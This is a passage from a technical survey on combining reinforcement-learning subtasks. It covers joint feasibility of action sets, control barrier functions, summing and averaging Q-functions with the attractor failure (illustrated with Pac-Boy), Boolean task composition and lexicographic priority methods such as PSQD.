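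The theorem does not apply if a set has a gap. Suppose a robot's steering runs from −1 to 1, and the first subtask, avoiding an obstacle straight ahead, rules out everything between −0.5 and 0.5. A second subtask accepts −1 to 0.2, and a third accepts −0.2 to 1. Each pair of subtasks overlaps, but the second and third overlap only from −0.2 to 0.2, where the robot would hit the obstacle, so no steering value is acceptable to all three.

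With nine dimensions and 12 constraining subtasks, Helly's theorem would require 66 tests of ten subtasks each, so one joint test is much simpler. The theorem is more useful for explaining a failure, because it guarantees that some group of at most ten subtasks has no common action. Finite action lists have a similar limit, even without convexity. If the joint set is empty, every action has at least one subtask that rules it out, and picking one such subtask per action gives a conflicting group no larger than the number of actions.

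### Compatible control barrier functions

Control engineers have proved more about joint feasibility than reinforcement learning researchers have, mainly for control barrier functions. A barrier function h gives each state a number that is zero or more if the robot is safe. The robot's input must keep h from falling faster than αh, where α is a positive constant, so the limit on how fast h can fall tightens as the robot nears the edge of the safe region. For many machines, this condition is a linear inequality on the input. Several barriers are compatible in a state if at least one allowed input satisfies all their inequalities.

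In a simple example, a quantity y has to stay between y_min and y_max, and an input u sets its rate of change. The barrier condition for the lower limit requires u ≥ −α(y − y_min), and the one for the upper limit requires u ≤ α(y_max − y). These conditions restrict u from opposite sides, but some input always satisfies both, because the upper bound on u exceeds the lower bound by α(y_max − y_min), which is positive for every y.

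Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, prove a general version for machines with as many inputs as quantities to be kept within limits. The barriers are compatible if the inputs can control the quantities independently, every lower limit is below its upper limit, and the constant that multiplies the distance to each limit is positive. The result covers nonlinear machines and quantities that respond to the input only after several steps of integration, as position responds to acceleration. But it assumes unlimited inputs, so a common input may not exist if a motor has too little power.

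Spiller, Isbono and Schitz (2025), in *Feasibility of multiple robust control barrier functions for bounding box constraints*, include input limits and disturbances such as wind. They consider a single position that has to stay in a band of constant width D. If the machine starts in the safe set, a common input exists at all later times when both barriers use the same constant α and

α ≥ 2w √(2 / (D · b)),

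where w is the largest acceleration the disturbance can cause and b is the braking acceleration the machine can still guarantee against it. Their example is an aircraft in a band 20 metres high, with w = 5 m/s² and b = 0.1329 m/s², which requires α to be at least about 8.7. If b is zero the formula gives no finite value, so the guarantee depends on having some braking power in reserve.

A machine may also have more than two limits on the same input. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, show that constraints that restrict the input along the same direction reduce to lower and upper bounds on one number. Once the motor's own limits are included, the constraints are compatible exactly when the highest lower bound is no greater than the lowest upper bound. If there are several independent directions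 and the motor limits are also independent, the designer can check each direction separately.

These proofs depend on inequalities that are linear in the input, so they do not apply to learned Q-functions. The interval test still works for a single continuous action if each subtask's near-optimal set is an interval.

### Errors in Q-values and untested states

Errors in the Q-values can change the result of the test. If every Q-value is within r of its true value, a subtask's best value may be r too high while another action's value is r too low. Each loss can therefore be wrong by up to 2r, and so can the margin. Li and Shen prove the same bound for their loss tables. A margin below −2r shows that the joint set is empty, a margin of 2r or more shows that it is not, and a margin in between leaves the question undecided. The left-right pair has a margin of −0.5, so its joint set is empty as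 long as the errors are smaller than 0.25.

If a simulator is available, the designer can estimate r by running each subtask's policy many times after each action. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Li and Shen's method gives

r = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N))

for K different values, N independent runs for each and a probability of at most δ that any estimate is off by more than r. Three subtasks and five actions give K = 15. With 1,000 runs each and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.057, so the margin is uncertain by about 0.11. The bound holds for all the values at once, so it remains valid if the designer first searches the results for the worst conflict. It covers only random error. Any systematic error, such as a simulator that differs from the real robot, has to be added to r.

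All of this concerns a single state, and an agent may visit millions. Testing a sample of them can miss conflicts in between, as Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026) show in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* with a one-dimensional example. Two constraints limit an input u that may range from 0 to 10:

| State x | Lower bound on u | Upper bound on u | Common input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.625 | yes |
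| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.36 | no |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | yes |

Under some conditions, tests at the corners of a region can cover everything inside it. In one case, a single input that works at every corner also works between them if, with that input held fixed, each slack is a concave function of the state. Concavity means that the slack between any two states never falls below the straight line joining its values at those states. A designer could seldom prove this for a neural network.

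Tan and Dimarogonas use a grid instead. If no slack can change by more than L per unit of distance between states, and the margin in one state is m > 0, the input that achieves this margin is acceptable everywhere within a distance of m/L. Their algorithm calculates the margin at the centre of each grid cell and stops if it finds a negative one. It accepts a cell if the whole cell lies within m/L of its centre, and divides the remaining area into smaller cells.

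In a two-dimensional example with inputs limited to 3 in each direction, the algorithm started with 200 cells, needed 4,869 in its second round, and proved compatibility in 169 seconds. With inputs limited to 2, it took 23 seconds to find a state that was safe but had a margin of −0.36. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, which makes the method impractical for most robots. If the designer sets a smallest cell size, the algorithm may end without a decision and give only an upper limit on the margin that the constraints can guarantee everywhere. A learned Q-function adds the problem of finding a value of L that is correct and small enough to be useful.

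### Symptoms in code

Code that skips the test may fail without an obvious error. Besides endless sampling and a silent choice of the first action on the list, an empty joint set can produce strange probabilities. Many programs exclude actions by changing their scores before a softmax, the exponential rule that turns scores into probabilities. The result depends on how they do it:

| How the code excludes an action | Result if it excludes every action |
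|---|---|
| Sets its score to −∞ before the softmax | Every probability is "not a number" (NaN) |
| Sets its score to −10⁸ before the softmax | All forbidden actions are equally likely |
| Subtracts 10⁸ from its score before the softmax | With 64-bit numbers, roughly the original policy, as if nothing were forbidden; with 32-bit numbers, the usual default for neural networks, rounding erases small differences between scores, so actions with similar scores become equally likely |
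| Sets its probability to 0, then divides by the total | Zero divided by zero, which is also NaN |

These results follow from ordinary floating-point arithmetic, although a library may add checks. NaN is the easiest symptom to notice, because it spreads through later calculations and can turn all of a network's parameters into NaN after one training update. But every "less than" or "greater than" comparison with NaN is false, so a check for a margin below zero will not catch it. The large finite numbers are more dangerous, because they produce valid probabilities and the agent carries out a forbidden action.

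Controllers based on barrier functions usually report an explicit failure when no common action exists. Ramachandiran and Kalaimani's algorithm returns "Infeasible" instead of an input, and Yang and He's controller stops if the margin is negative. In their experiments, Yang and He counted a state as infeasible only when the solver's status and a separately calculated margin both indicated infeasibility. An arbiter can likewise calculate the margin before it normalises any probabilities and, whenever the margin is negative, log the state, the closest action and, where the dual form applies, the weights.

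## Adding or averaging the separate value functions

An arbiter that adds the subtasks' Q-values avoids the problem of an empty joint action set. At least one action in a finite set has the largest sum, so the arbiter always has an action to execute. However, its output does not show whether the subtasks agree or conflict.

For the robot in front of the obstacle, the sums are:

| Action | Avoidance Q-value | Goal Q-value | Sum | Total loss |
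|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Go around | −0.1 | 6 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| Go through | −10 | 8 | −2 | 10 |

The robot goes around. No action satisfies both the tolerance of 0.2 for avoidance and the tolerance of 1 for the goal, but the sum does not use these tolerances.

The action with the largest sum of Q-values has the smallest total loss, shown in the last column, because each subtask's best Q-value is the same whichever action the arbiter considers. A joint action set limits each subtask's loss separately, but when the rule minimises the total, nearly all of the loss can fall on one subtask. The total still provides a partial test, because the joint set must be empty if the smallest total loss exceeds the sum of the tolerances. Here the set is empty, since the smallest total loss is 2.1 and the tolerances sum to 1.2.

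### Q-decomposition

Adding Q-values makes sense only if they all forecast the same future. Russell and Zimdars achieve this by training each subtask with Sarsa, a learning rule whose name stands for state, action, reward, state, action. After each step, subtask i applies the update

Q_i(s, a) ← Q_i(s, a) + η [r_i + γQ_i(s′, a′) − Q_i(s, a)]

where η is the learning rate and a′ is the action that the arbiter chooses next. Q-learning would use subtask i's own best action in place of a′.

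Adding these updates over all subtasks gives the same update formula, but with the summed Q-function and the summed reward. If a′ is the action with the largest summed Q-value, this is ordinary Q-learning on the total reward. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues prove this in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* for subtasks that all observe the full state. Russell and Zimdars conclude that using Sarsa in the subtasks leads to a globally optimal policy, but using Q-learning separately in each subtask does not. A globally optimal policy maximizes the total reward, so it may still do very badly on one subtask.

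The subtasks' values add up under any policy that the subtasks share, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) uses this in continuous control, with one neural-network output per reward component. The first version did worse than a standard algorithm with a single output, but after two changes to the training procedure it did slightly better on average over eight simulated environments. Learning the values separately therefore need not reduce performance much.

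The Q-functions are now harder to reuse, because each one depends on the arbiter's policy and therefore on all the other subtasks. If the designer adds a subtask, the arbiter's choices change, and the old Q-functions estimate returns under a policy that the agent no longer follows. They need further training, which rules out zero-shot combination.

### The illusion of control

A designer who adds greedy Q-functions without retraining them carries the illusion of control over into the sum. Laroche and colleagues derive the resulting error from Bellman's equation. Adding the separate equations gives

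Σ_i Q_i(s, a) = E[Σ_i r_i] + γE[Σ_i max_a′ Q_i(s′, a′)]

whereas the Q-function for the total reward should satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[Σ_i r_i] + γE[max_a′ Q(s′, a′)].

The first equation maximizes over the next action separately for each subtask, while the second uses one action for all of them. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, and it is larger whenever the subtasks have no best action in common. The summed value is therefore too high for states where the subtasks' best actions will conflict.

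*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes an agent that weighs two moral theories, utilitarianism and deontology, in a version of the trolley problem where it can lie to a guard and then push a large man in front of the trolley. Lying is useful only if the agent then pushes the man. With Q-learning, the agent in many cases lied and then did not push. The utilitarian value of lying included the benefit of the later push, but at the next step the deontological objection could outweigh that benefit. A variant of Sarsa never led to this outcome.

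### Attractors

The same error can stop an agent completely. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent can take one of two goals, either of which ends the episode, or wait where it is. Suppose both goals give a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9:

| Action | Subtask 1's greedy Q-value | Subtask 2's greedy Q-value | Sum | Best total actually possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
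| Take goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Waiting has the highest sum because subtask 1's value is calculated as if the agent will take goal 1 next, and subtask 2's as if it will take goal 2, but the agent can only do one of these. Waiting leaves the state and the sums unchanged, so the agent keeps waiting and never receives a reward.

The agent waits whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is greater than the larger reward. If the rewards are equal, it waits for any γ above 0.5. If γ is 0.9 and one goal is worth 1, the agent takes the other goal only if it is worth more than 9. Breaking ties at random does not help, because waiting has a higher combined value than going to either goal.

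Learning under the arbiter's policy corrects the mistake. If the agent always waits, the Sarsa value of waiting falls towards zero for both subtasks, so taking a goal, whose values sum to 1, becomes the better choice. Once the agent takes goal 1 at every opportunity, waiting has a value of 0.9 for subtask 1 and 0 for subtask 2, for a total of 0.9.

Laroche and colleagues call a state an attractor if no action's summed value exceeds γ times the sum of the subtasks' best values there. That product is the value the agent would expect from staying put for one step. The agent can get stuck even without a waiting action. In one of their examples, it stands in a two-by-two square with eight pieces of fruit around the edge, two next to each cell. If γ is above 0.5, moving to another cell of the square scores higher than eating a fruit. By symmetry, the agent faces the same choice in the new cell,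 so it keeps moving and never eats.

A problem has no attractors if no action ever sets any subtask back by more than one turn. Laroche and colleagues give the example of a scheduler that divides resources among jobs. Navigation rarely meets this condition, because walking towards one goal usually means walking away from another. Laroche and colleagues also prove that attractors cannot occur in deterministic problems with non-negative rewards if the agent can undo every move and γ is at most 1/(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions. They put the threshold for actually getting stuck at 1/(|A| − 2). With four directions of movement, these values are 1/3 and 1/2.

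### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues tested this in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves through an 11-by-11 maze with 76 open positions. At the start of each game, each of the other 75 positions has a 50 per cent chance of holding a piece of fruit. The player gains 1 point for eating a piece and loses 10 for touching either of two randomly moving ghosts. A game ends when the fruit is gone or after 300 steps. The game has about 10²⁸ states, too many for a table, but the subtasks are small. Each possible piece of fruit has its own Q-function over the player's 76 positions, and each ghost has one over the 5,776 combinations of its position and the player's. The arbiter adds about 40 Q-functions at the start of a typical game.

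The experiment compared three learning rules, which differ in what each subtask assumes about later actions:

| Learning rule | Assumed later actions | Convergence guaranteed | Attractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | The subtask's own best action | Yes | Possible |
| Random policy | All actions equally likely | Yes | None |
| Arbiter's policy | The action with the largest sum | Not in general | None |

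With γ = 0.9, the greedy rule performed very badly. With γ = 0.4, which is below the threshold of 1/2, it had the best results of all the methods. The arbiter's-policy rule came close to those results even with γ = 0.9. Two deep reinforcement learning systems with a single value function stopped improving at a score of about 20, while a perfect player would average at most 37.5.

The arbiter's-policy rule fell slightly short of the best result because its guarantee requires every subtask to observe the full state. A fruit subtask in Pac-Boy observes only the player's position, which is not enough to predict when a ghost or another piece of fruit will change the arbiter's choice. This is a serious limitation, since problems are split largely to make the subtasks small. The random-policy rule made the agent too cautious because it assumed that every later move near a ghost would be random.

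A low γ is a fragile remedy because it makes distant rewards very small. A piece of fruit ten moves away is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, with γ = 0.9, but only about 0.0003 with γ = 0.4. This matters little in Pac-Boy, since going to the nearest fruit is a decent strategy. But when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to every reward, the arbiter's-policy rule with γ = 0.9 did better than the greedy rule with γ = 0.4, even when the noise in the arbiter's-policy rule's rewards had 100 times the variance. With γ = 0.4, the value of distant fruit was too small to detect through the noise.

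They also mixed the rules, using greedy values for the ghosts and the arbiter's policy for the fruit, and got very good results with a high γ. Ghosts only repel the player, so their greedy values do not create an attractor. A designer may therefore be able to keep greedy values for some subtasks, such as those that only involve avoiding something, and retrain the rest.

### Greedy sums for opposed rewards

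If r₂ = −r₁, the greedy Q-functions add up to γE[W(s′)], where W(s′) is the difference between the highest and lowest r₁ returns achievable from s′. The arbiter therefore picks the action that leads to the largest expected difference, even though the true total reward is zero whatever it does.

In the corridor with two doors, the agent walks to the fork and stays there, because the values for waiting sum to 1.8 and the values for each door sum to 0. If the building also has a second fork five steps away, with doors worth 10 and −10, the agent walks to that fork and waits there instead.

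The false value can also outweigh a real reward. Suppose the first fork has an exit that ends the run, and a third subtask gives a reward R for taking it. The summed value is R for exiting and 0.9 × (2 + R) for waiting, because each subtask's value is calculated as if its own preferred action will be taken on the next step. The agent therefore takes the exit only if R is greater than 18, whereas an agent trained on the total reward would take it for any positive R.

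Q-decomposition removes this false value. The two opposed Q-functions are exact negatives of each other under any shared policy, so they cancel when added, just as the rewards do when one agent trains on their sum, and the arbiter again has no sign of a conflict.

### Averaging soft policies

Haarnoja and colleagues average soft Q-functions, which allows them to bound the error. For two subtasks, the average

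Q_avg = ½(Q₁ + Q₂)

serves as an estimate of the best soft Q-function for the reward ½(r₁ + r₂). The resulting policy is proportional to √(π₁π₂), the geometric mean of the two policies. An action needs a reasonable probability under both policies to be likely under the combined one.

Their bound, for an entropy weight of α = 1, uses the Rényi divergence of order ½ between the two policies:

D(s) = −2 log ∫ √(π₁(a | s) π₂(a | s)) da

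The average is never too low, and it is too high by at most C(s, a), where

C(s, a) = γE[D(s′) + max_a′ C(s′, a′)].

This is Bellman's equation with the divergence in place of the reward. C is the total disagreement that an adversary could collect by steering the agent into the states where the policies differ most. A second recursion bounds how much the combined policy loses compared with the best one:

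L(s, a) = γE[C(s′, a′) + L(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from the combined policy.

Haarnoja and colleagues expect the bound to be loose, and it is for the left-right pair on an endless line. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, D is 0.32 in every state, which makes C about 2.9 and L about 26, but the true loss is zero. The averaged reward is zero everywhere, so the best soft policy chooses all speeds with equal probability, and averaging the two Q-functions gives exactly that policy.

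If two policies have no action in common in a state, the integral in D is zero and D is infinite. C is then infinite for every action that could later lead the agent to that state, so the bound gives no guarantee for those actions. The average can still be finite and yield an action. Soft policies with bounded Q-values always have actions in common, because each gives every action some probability. This problem can arise with deterministic policies and with policies that give forbidden actions zero probability.

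An infinite divergence does not imply an infinite error either. For a general entropy weight, what enters the exact error is the divergence multiplied by α/2. On the endless line, this product approaches 1 as α falls, even though the divergence itself grows without limit:

| Entropy weight α | Divergence D | α × D/2 | Amount by which the average is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
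| 0.1 | 14 | 0.70 | 6.3 |
| 0.01 | 189 | 0.95 | 8.5 |
| Limit at 0 | Infinite | 1 | 9 |

The limit of 1 is the average of the two subtasks' losses, which add up to 2 for every action on this line. The limit of 9 is half the greedy sum γW = 18. Averaging soft Q-functions therefore produces the same illusion of control as adding greedy ones, but a larger entropy weight makes the illusion milder.

Haarnoja and colleagues report encouraging results, but for compatible subtasks. They trained a simulated arm to push a cylinder to the left, middle, right or bottom of a table, then combined "bottom" with each of the other three. The averaged soft policies left the cylinder 0.09 to 0.15 from the target, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for policies trained on the combined goal directly. They did not report combining left with right. In the Lego experiment, the averaged policy succeeded in all ten trials.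 The stacking policy alone hit the obstacle every time, though it still stacked the blocks in three trials.

### Correcting the average

Hunt and colleagues call the averaging method "compositional optimism" and show that it fails in their left-right grid task. The averaged policy does not commit to either side, so it collects much less reward than an agent that picks one.

A second failure occurs when the best option is a compromise that neither subtask's policy has learned to pursue. In one example, a point moves on a plane with three reward areas. The first area gives 1 to subtask 1 only, the second gives 1 to subtask 2 only, and the third gives 0.75 to both. With equal weights, the first two are worth 0.5 each and the third is worth 0.75. Each subtask's policy goes to its own area, and both start by moving left and down. The averaged Q-function therefore favours that direction, because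 it counts the rewards from both exclusive areas as if the agent could be in both at once. As a result, the agent misses the shared area.

Their remedy is to learn the error and subtract it. For a reward br₁ + (1 − b)r₂, with b between 0 and 1, the exact soft Q-function is

Q_b = bQ₁ + (1 − b)Q₂ − C_b

C_b(s, a) = −αγE[log ∫ π₁(a′ | s′)^b π₂(a′ | s′)^(1−b) exp(−C_b(s′, a′)/α) da′]

The correction grows with how much the policies will disagree in later states. If the policies had no overlap in some next state, the integral would be zero, C_b would be infinite and the corrected value would be −∞, just as for an empty joint action set. The theorem's conditions exclude this case because they keep soft Q-values bounded.

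In the point-mass task, the corrected policy took the agent to the shared area, but the averaged one did not. The correction also worked on a simulated arm with five joints, a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant" robot. It needs no new trials with the combined reward, since the agent can learn it from experience gathered for the original subtasks. However, it needs another neural network for each pair of policies, and Hunt and colleagues note that the estimation becomes much harder with more than two subtasks. A version that takes less computation learns the correction only for equal weights and rescales it by 4b(1 − b) for other weights. This version did almost as well in every task except the point mass.

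They also tested generalised policy improvement, which does not assume that the agent can follow two policies at once. It evaluates each trained policy on the combined reward and scores each action by the best of these values. The resulting policy is at least as good as every policy it starts from. The method did well on left-right but poorly on the grid version of the task with a shared reward area, where neither original policy is good.

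The correction makes the value predictions more accurate, but it does not resolve the conflict between the subtasks. If two subtasks are exact opposites and have equal weights, the agent still moves at random even when the correction is perfect.

### Logical combinations of goals

Averaging also represents "and" poorly. If one task is to reach the left side of a room and another is to reach the bottom, averaging gives an agent at the top left half the reward for completing only one task. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) avoids this by treating tasks as logical statements. The reward for "and" is the smaller of the two tasks' rewards, the reward for "or" is the larger, and "not" swaps the high and low rewards.

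These operations don't work on ordinary Q-functions, which give the value of reaching the nearest goal and may contain no information about a more distant goal that both tasks share. The method instead learns an extended Q-function Q(s, g, a), the value of taking action a in state s when the agent is heading for goal g, with a large penalty for ending anywhere else. For "and", the agent takes the smaller of the two tasks' values for each state, goal and action, then chooses the action with the highest value over all goals. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that this gives the optimal policy without further training if the tasks share a deterministic environment and their rewards differ only in the final states. The full algebra also requires each final state to give one of only two possible rewards. The example with two doors meets these conditions, but tasks that reward moving left or right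 at every step do not.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, reduce such a task to the set of goals that give the high reward. "And" is then the intersection of two sets. They prove that the agent needs only two extended Q-functions, one for the task where every goal gives the high reward and one for the "empty" task where every goal gives the low reward. For each goal, the combined function equals the first Q-function if the goal is in the set and the second if not.

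If the two goal sets share no goals, the combination is the empty task. Its Q-values are finite, so the agent still acts. In the test environment, a grid of rooms, reaching a desired goal gives a reward of 2, reaching any other goal gives −0.1, and each step subtracts 0.1. If the nearest goal is four steps away, its value is 1.6 when every goal is desired and −0.5 when none is. The difference is 2.1 for every goal the agent can reach, so the best action is the same in both cases, and an agent given an impossible instruction walks to the nearest goal. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof observe that the two policies look alike but differ in their range of values, and they leave both tasks out of their evaluation.

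At the fork, neither waiting nor going through a door satisfies both subtasks, and which one the agent does depends on the rule for combining them. An agent that adds greedy Q-functions waits forever. An agent that combines "left door" and "right door" with "and" goes through one of them at once, because both doors give the low reward and waiting would lower its total reward further.

Goal sets make the conflict easy to detect, because the arbiter can intersect two lists before the agent moves, without searching over actions or estimating errors in Q-values. But the exact policies do not carry over to random environments. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct a random environment in which every non-empty set of goals has a different best action. With 16 goals, there are 65,535 such sets, so no small collection of Q-functions can cover them all.

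### Reward scale

Sums and averages also depend on the units the designer chooses for each reward. In the obstacle example, multiplying the goal's Q-values by 5 gives sums of 5 for backing off, 29.9 for going around and 30 for going through. The robot now drives into the obstacle, although neither subtask's ranking of the actions has changed. With a joint action set and an avoidance tolerance of 0.2, the same change has no effect, because the goal's Q-values are only used to choose among the actions that avoidance allows.

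*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) tested this with a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf. One subtask gives a reward of 1 for food and −0.1 for every other step. The other gives −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every other step. Multiplying the wolf subtask's rewards by 10, as another programmer might have done, lowered the agent's score on a separate measure of food and survival. The illusion of control did not cause this drop, because the agent used Sarsa and a summing arbiter.

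Simpkins and Isbell cite a 2006 proof by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, adapted from the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting, that no arbiter choosing among three or more actions can meet five conditions at once. The arbiter would have to work with any set of subtasks, follow their unanimous preferences, compare two actions without regard to a third, ignore the scale of each subtask's values, and prevent any one subtask from always determining the choice. An arbiter that sums the values does not meet the condition on scale.

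Their own method, Arbi-Q, trains the arbiter as a separate learner with its own reward, and the arbiter chooses which subtask controls the next step. The tenfold change did not affect Arbi-Q's score. But the designer has to write one more reward function, which must express the trade-off between the subtasks. The arbiter also cannot choose a compromise between them. In front of the obstacle, it could let the avoidance subtask back off or the goal subtask drive through, but neither subtask would go around.

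A designer who keeps the sum can still measure whether one subtask dominates. MacGlashan and colleagues define a reward component's influence as the distance between the agent's best action and the action that would be best without that component. The size of a component's Q-values is a poor measure of its influence, because the component may add a large but nearly equal amount to every action's value and so barely affect the choice. In the left-right example, the agent earns 1 per unit of leftward speed and 1.01 per unit of rightward speed, so it moves right at full speed. Removing the leftward reward doesn't change its action, so that reward's influence is 0. Removing the rightward reward makes it move left at full speed, so that reward's influence is 2.

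## Ranking the subtasks and adapting them in order

Sums and averages let a large reward for one subtask outweigh a loss to another. Ranking the subtasks in a *priority order* prevents this. It can also rule out empty joint action sets, but only if the arbiter looks for each subtask's best action among the actions that higher-ranked subtasks still allow.

### Early priority orders

*Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) traces ranked criteria to Mitten's 1974 work on decision problems with a fixed number of steps and Sobel's 1975 work on problems with no last step. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári brought ranked criteria to reinforcement learning in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998). Their example is Leibniz's ass, a hungry animal midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the food from the other, but both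 are safe while it stands in the middle. An ass that refuses to lose either plate never moves, like the agent that waits forever at the fork, and it starves.

Gábor and colleagues keep separate totals for food eaten and plates stolen. Food ranks first, but anything beyond what the ass needs to survive adds nothing to the food total. All policies that keep the ass alive therefore tie on food and are ranked by the number of thefts.

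The cap is there to create ties, because a lower criterion has an effect only if the higher one leaves several options. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a general version in which the user caps every objective except the last, and all values above a cap count as equal. A tolerance also creates ties, but it is measured down from the best available value, so the designer need not know in advance what the agent can achieve.

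Sometimes a ranking needs neither device. The agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) first minimises the expected number of norm violations and considers its ordinary reward last. If several actions lead to no violations, they tie without a cap.

Gábor and colleagues' 1998 learner keeps the actions with the highest value on the first criterion, then keeps the best of those on the second, and so on. They argue that it converges one criterion at a time. Nothing lower in the ranking affects the first Q-function, so the learner can learn it as usual. Once the set of best actions on the first criterion stops changing, learning the second Q-function is an ordinary problem with fewer actions. They warn that a direct extension of Q-learning would wrongly take the second criterion's maximum over all actions.

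Learned values rarely tie exactly, so a small estimation error can remove an action that is as good as the best one. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows a tolerance at each rank and proves that its algorithms converge to policies that are optimal under the ranking.

Gábor and colleagues tested their method on tic-tac-toe, with not losing as the first criterion and a short game as the second. They trained learners against five opponents, ranging from perfect to completely random. A learner with only the first criterion avoided defeat in 73 to 76 per cent of the final positions it could reach, and a learner with both criteria did so in 85 to 100 per cent. This improvement was mainly a side effect of the second criterion's starting values, which made untried moves look attractive and so led the learner to explore more. The learner with only the first criterion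 did about as well once it had a standard exploration rule.

### Prioritized soft Q-decomposition

These methods compare actions one by one, which is impossible when actions are continuous. Robotics has a continuous counterpart called null-space control, in which a lower-priority command may act only in directions that do not disturb the higher-priority task. For example, an arm can move its elbow while its hand stays still. Null-space control chooses commands one step at a time, so a robot can get stuck. Rietz and colleagues (2022) give the example of a robot that drives straight at a goal behind a U-shaped obstacle and stops at the obstacle.

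In the same paper they proposed adding a weighted Q₂ to Q₁. The weight is close to 1 for actions near a local peak of Q₁ and close to 0 elsewhere. The weight reflects only local quality, so an action on a low peak could get the same weight as the best action. Their 2023 method, prioritized soft Q-decomposition (PSQD), instead compares each action with the best one.

The designer first trains each subtask alone with soft Q-learning. Each run produces a Q-function, a store of transitions (each recording a state, an action, the reward and the next state), and a network that turns random noise into actions from the soft policy.

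For each subtask except the last, the arbiter calculates an indicator c_i(s, a), which is 1 if the action is in subtask i's near-optimal set and 0 otherwise.

**Transformed rewards.** The logarithm of 1 is 0, and Rietz and colleagues set the logarithm of 0 to −∞. They use ln c_i as a new reward for each constraining subtask and leave the last reward unchanged. The agent's total reward for a step is then

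r(s, a) = ln c₁(s, a) + … + ln c_{n−1}(s, a) + r_n(s, a).

An allowed action gets a reward of r_n, and a forbidden one gets −∞. A Q-function also includes later rewards, but the later values of ln c_i are all zero because the combined policy never takes a forbidden action. This assumes that every later state has an allowed action. The transformed Q-function of subtask i is therefore ln c_i itself, and only Q_n needs more training.

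Rietz and colleagues describe their method as the first to express a ranked problem through a single reward function. But the designer cannot write that function down before training, because each c_i depends on a trained Q-function.

**The combined policy.** Applying the exponential rule to the sum of the transformed Q-functions gives a product:

π(a | s) ∝ c₁(s, a) × … × c_{n−1}(s, a) × exp Q_n(s, a)

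A single zero rules out the action, so a high value for the goal cannot make up for a low value for avoidance, although it can when the arbiter averages soft Q-functions.

The designer can use this policy immediately as a zero-shot combination, but Q_n is still subject to the illusion of control. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent needs three steps to reach the goal through an obstacle or 12 steps to go around it. The greedy goal value is 0.9², or 0.81, but the route around the obstacle, the only one permitted, has a value of 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31.

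PSQD corrects Q_n with the restricted update, which takes the soft maximum in the next state only over the joint action set. This amounts to ordinary soft Q-learning in a problem where the forbidden actions do not exist. Russell and Zimdars needed Sarsa because their arbiter might choose an action that no subtask would have chosen. PSQD's arbiter always follows the last subtask's soft policy over the allowed actions, so a form of Q-learning gives the right values for that subtask.

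Q-learning can use transitions collected by another policy, including those from the subtask's own separate training. Many of these transitions contain actions that higher-priority subtasks forbid. PSQD discards them and trains on the rest, which resemble data from the problem restricted to allowed actions. If the remaining data cover that problem well enough, the agent needs no new trials.

The first subtask needs no adaptation because nothing ranks above it. PSQD adapts the second subtask to the first, then the third to the first two, and so on. Each finished Q-function stays fixed while the ones below it train. If the designer later swaps two subtasks or inserts a new one, the adaptation has to start again from the highest rank that changed.

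### Why the set stays non-empty

Rietz and colleagues argue in an appendix that this sequence can never produce an empty joint set. A short proof by induction shows what the argument requires. Let B₀(s) be the set of all actions in state s. For each constraining subtask i, in order of rank, let

B_i(s) = all actions a in B_{i−1}(s) with max_{a′ in B_{i−1}(s)} Q_i(s, a′) − Q_i(s, a) ≤ ε_i.

B₀(s) is not empty, because the agent always has at least one action available. If B_{i−1}(s) is not empty, some action in it maximizes Q_i over the set. That action has a shortfall of zero, which is within any tolerance, so it is also in B_i(s). By induction, B_{n−1}(s), the set from which the last subtask chooses, is not empty.

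The proof requires a highest value to exist at each rank. A finite set of actions always has one. With continuous actions, a highest value exists if the Q-functions are continuous and the action space is bounded and includes its boundary. A soft policy over continuous actions also needs a set larger than a few isolated points, so it can still fail when the tolerance is zero.

The proof does not depend on how the designer trained the Q-functions, so the restricted rule gives a non-empty set even for a zero-shot combination. Adaptation is needed only to make the values accurate. The rule also works on a finite sample of candidate actions, since the best remaining candidate always passes.

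The proof fails if the arbiter takes the maximum over all actions, because a higher subtask may already have ruled out the subtask's best action, and every remaining action may fall too far short of it. Rietz and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. They define the ranked problem with a maximum over the policies that the higher subtasks allow, but their formula for c_i and their slides for a 2024 conference take the maximum over all actions.

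Their appendix states that an adapted Q-function gives −∞ to every forbidden action. A forbidden action can then never have the highest value, so a maximum over all actions gives the same result as a maximum over B_{i−1}(s). The code has to enforce this explicitly, because a neural network does not learn to output −∞. PSQD also discards the transitions with forbidden actions, so the network's values for those actions stay finite and may be high. An arbiter that uses the raw network output can therefore still produce an empty set after adaptation.

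### Left, right and up in order

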